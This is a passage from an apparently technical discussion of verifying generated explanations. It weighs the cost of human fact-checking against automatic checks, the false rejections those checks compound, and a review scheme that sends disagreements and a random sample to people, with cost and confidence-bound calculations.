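Cost is the most obvious objection. Min and colleagues paid $4 per text for human fact-checking, so reviewing 10,000 explanations at that rate would cost $40,000. Automatic checking can be slow. Chen and colleagues started from a fact-checker that took about two minutes per answer, and cut this to under five seconds by running many steps in parallel on 32 processors.

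A second objection is that every added check rejects some good explanations. If three checks each wrongly reject 10% of them and the errors are independent, about 27% fail at least one check. These rejections probably wouldn't be random. An alignment metric is most likely to reject correct explanations that are unusual, and a fact-checker is most likely to reject correct ones about obscure subjects.

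Both objections are weaker if people review only some of the explanations and an automatic rejection isn't final. The natural ones to review are those for which the automatic checks give conflicting results. High alignment with low precision suggests a false claim worded like the reference, while low alignment with high precision suggests a correct explanation that the reference doesn't cover. Both explanations in the worked example would go to a reviewer.

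People should also review a random sample of the explanations that passed both checks, because reviewing only the disagreements would miss every mistake the checks share. If the checks disagree on 800 of the 10,000 explanations and the sample contains 300 more, the cost falls to $4,400. If reviewers find nothing false in the sample, we can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the explanations that passed are false. This assumes the reviewers catch every false explanation they see. If they catch only half, the upper limit is about 2%.
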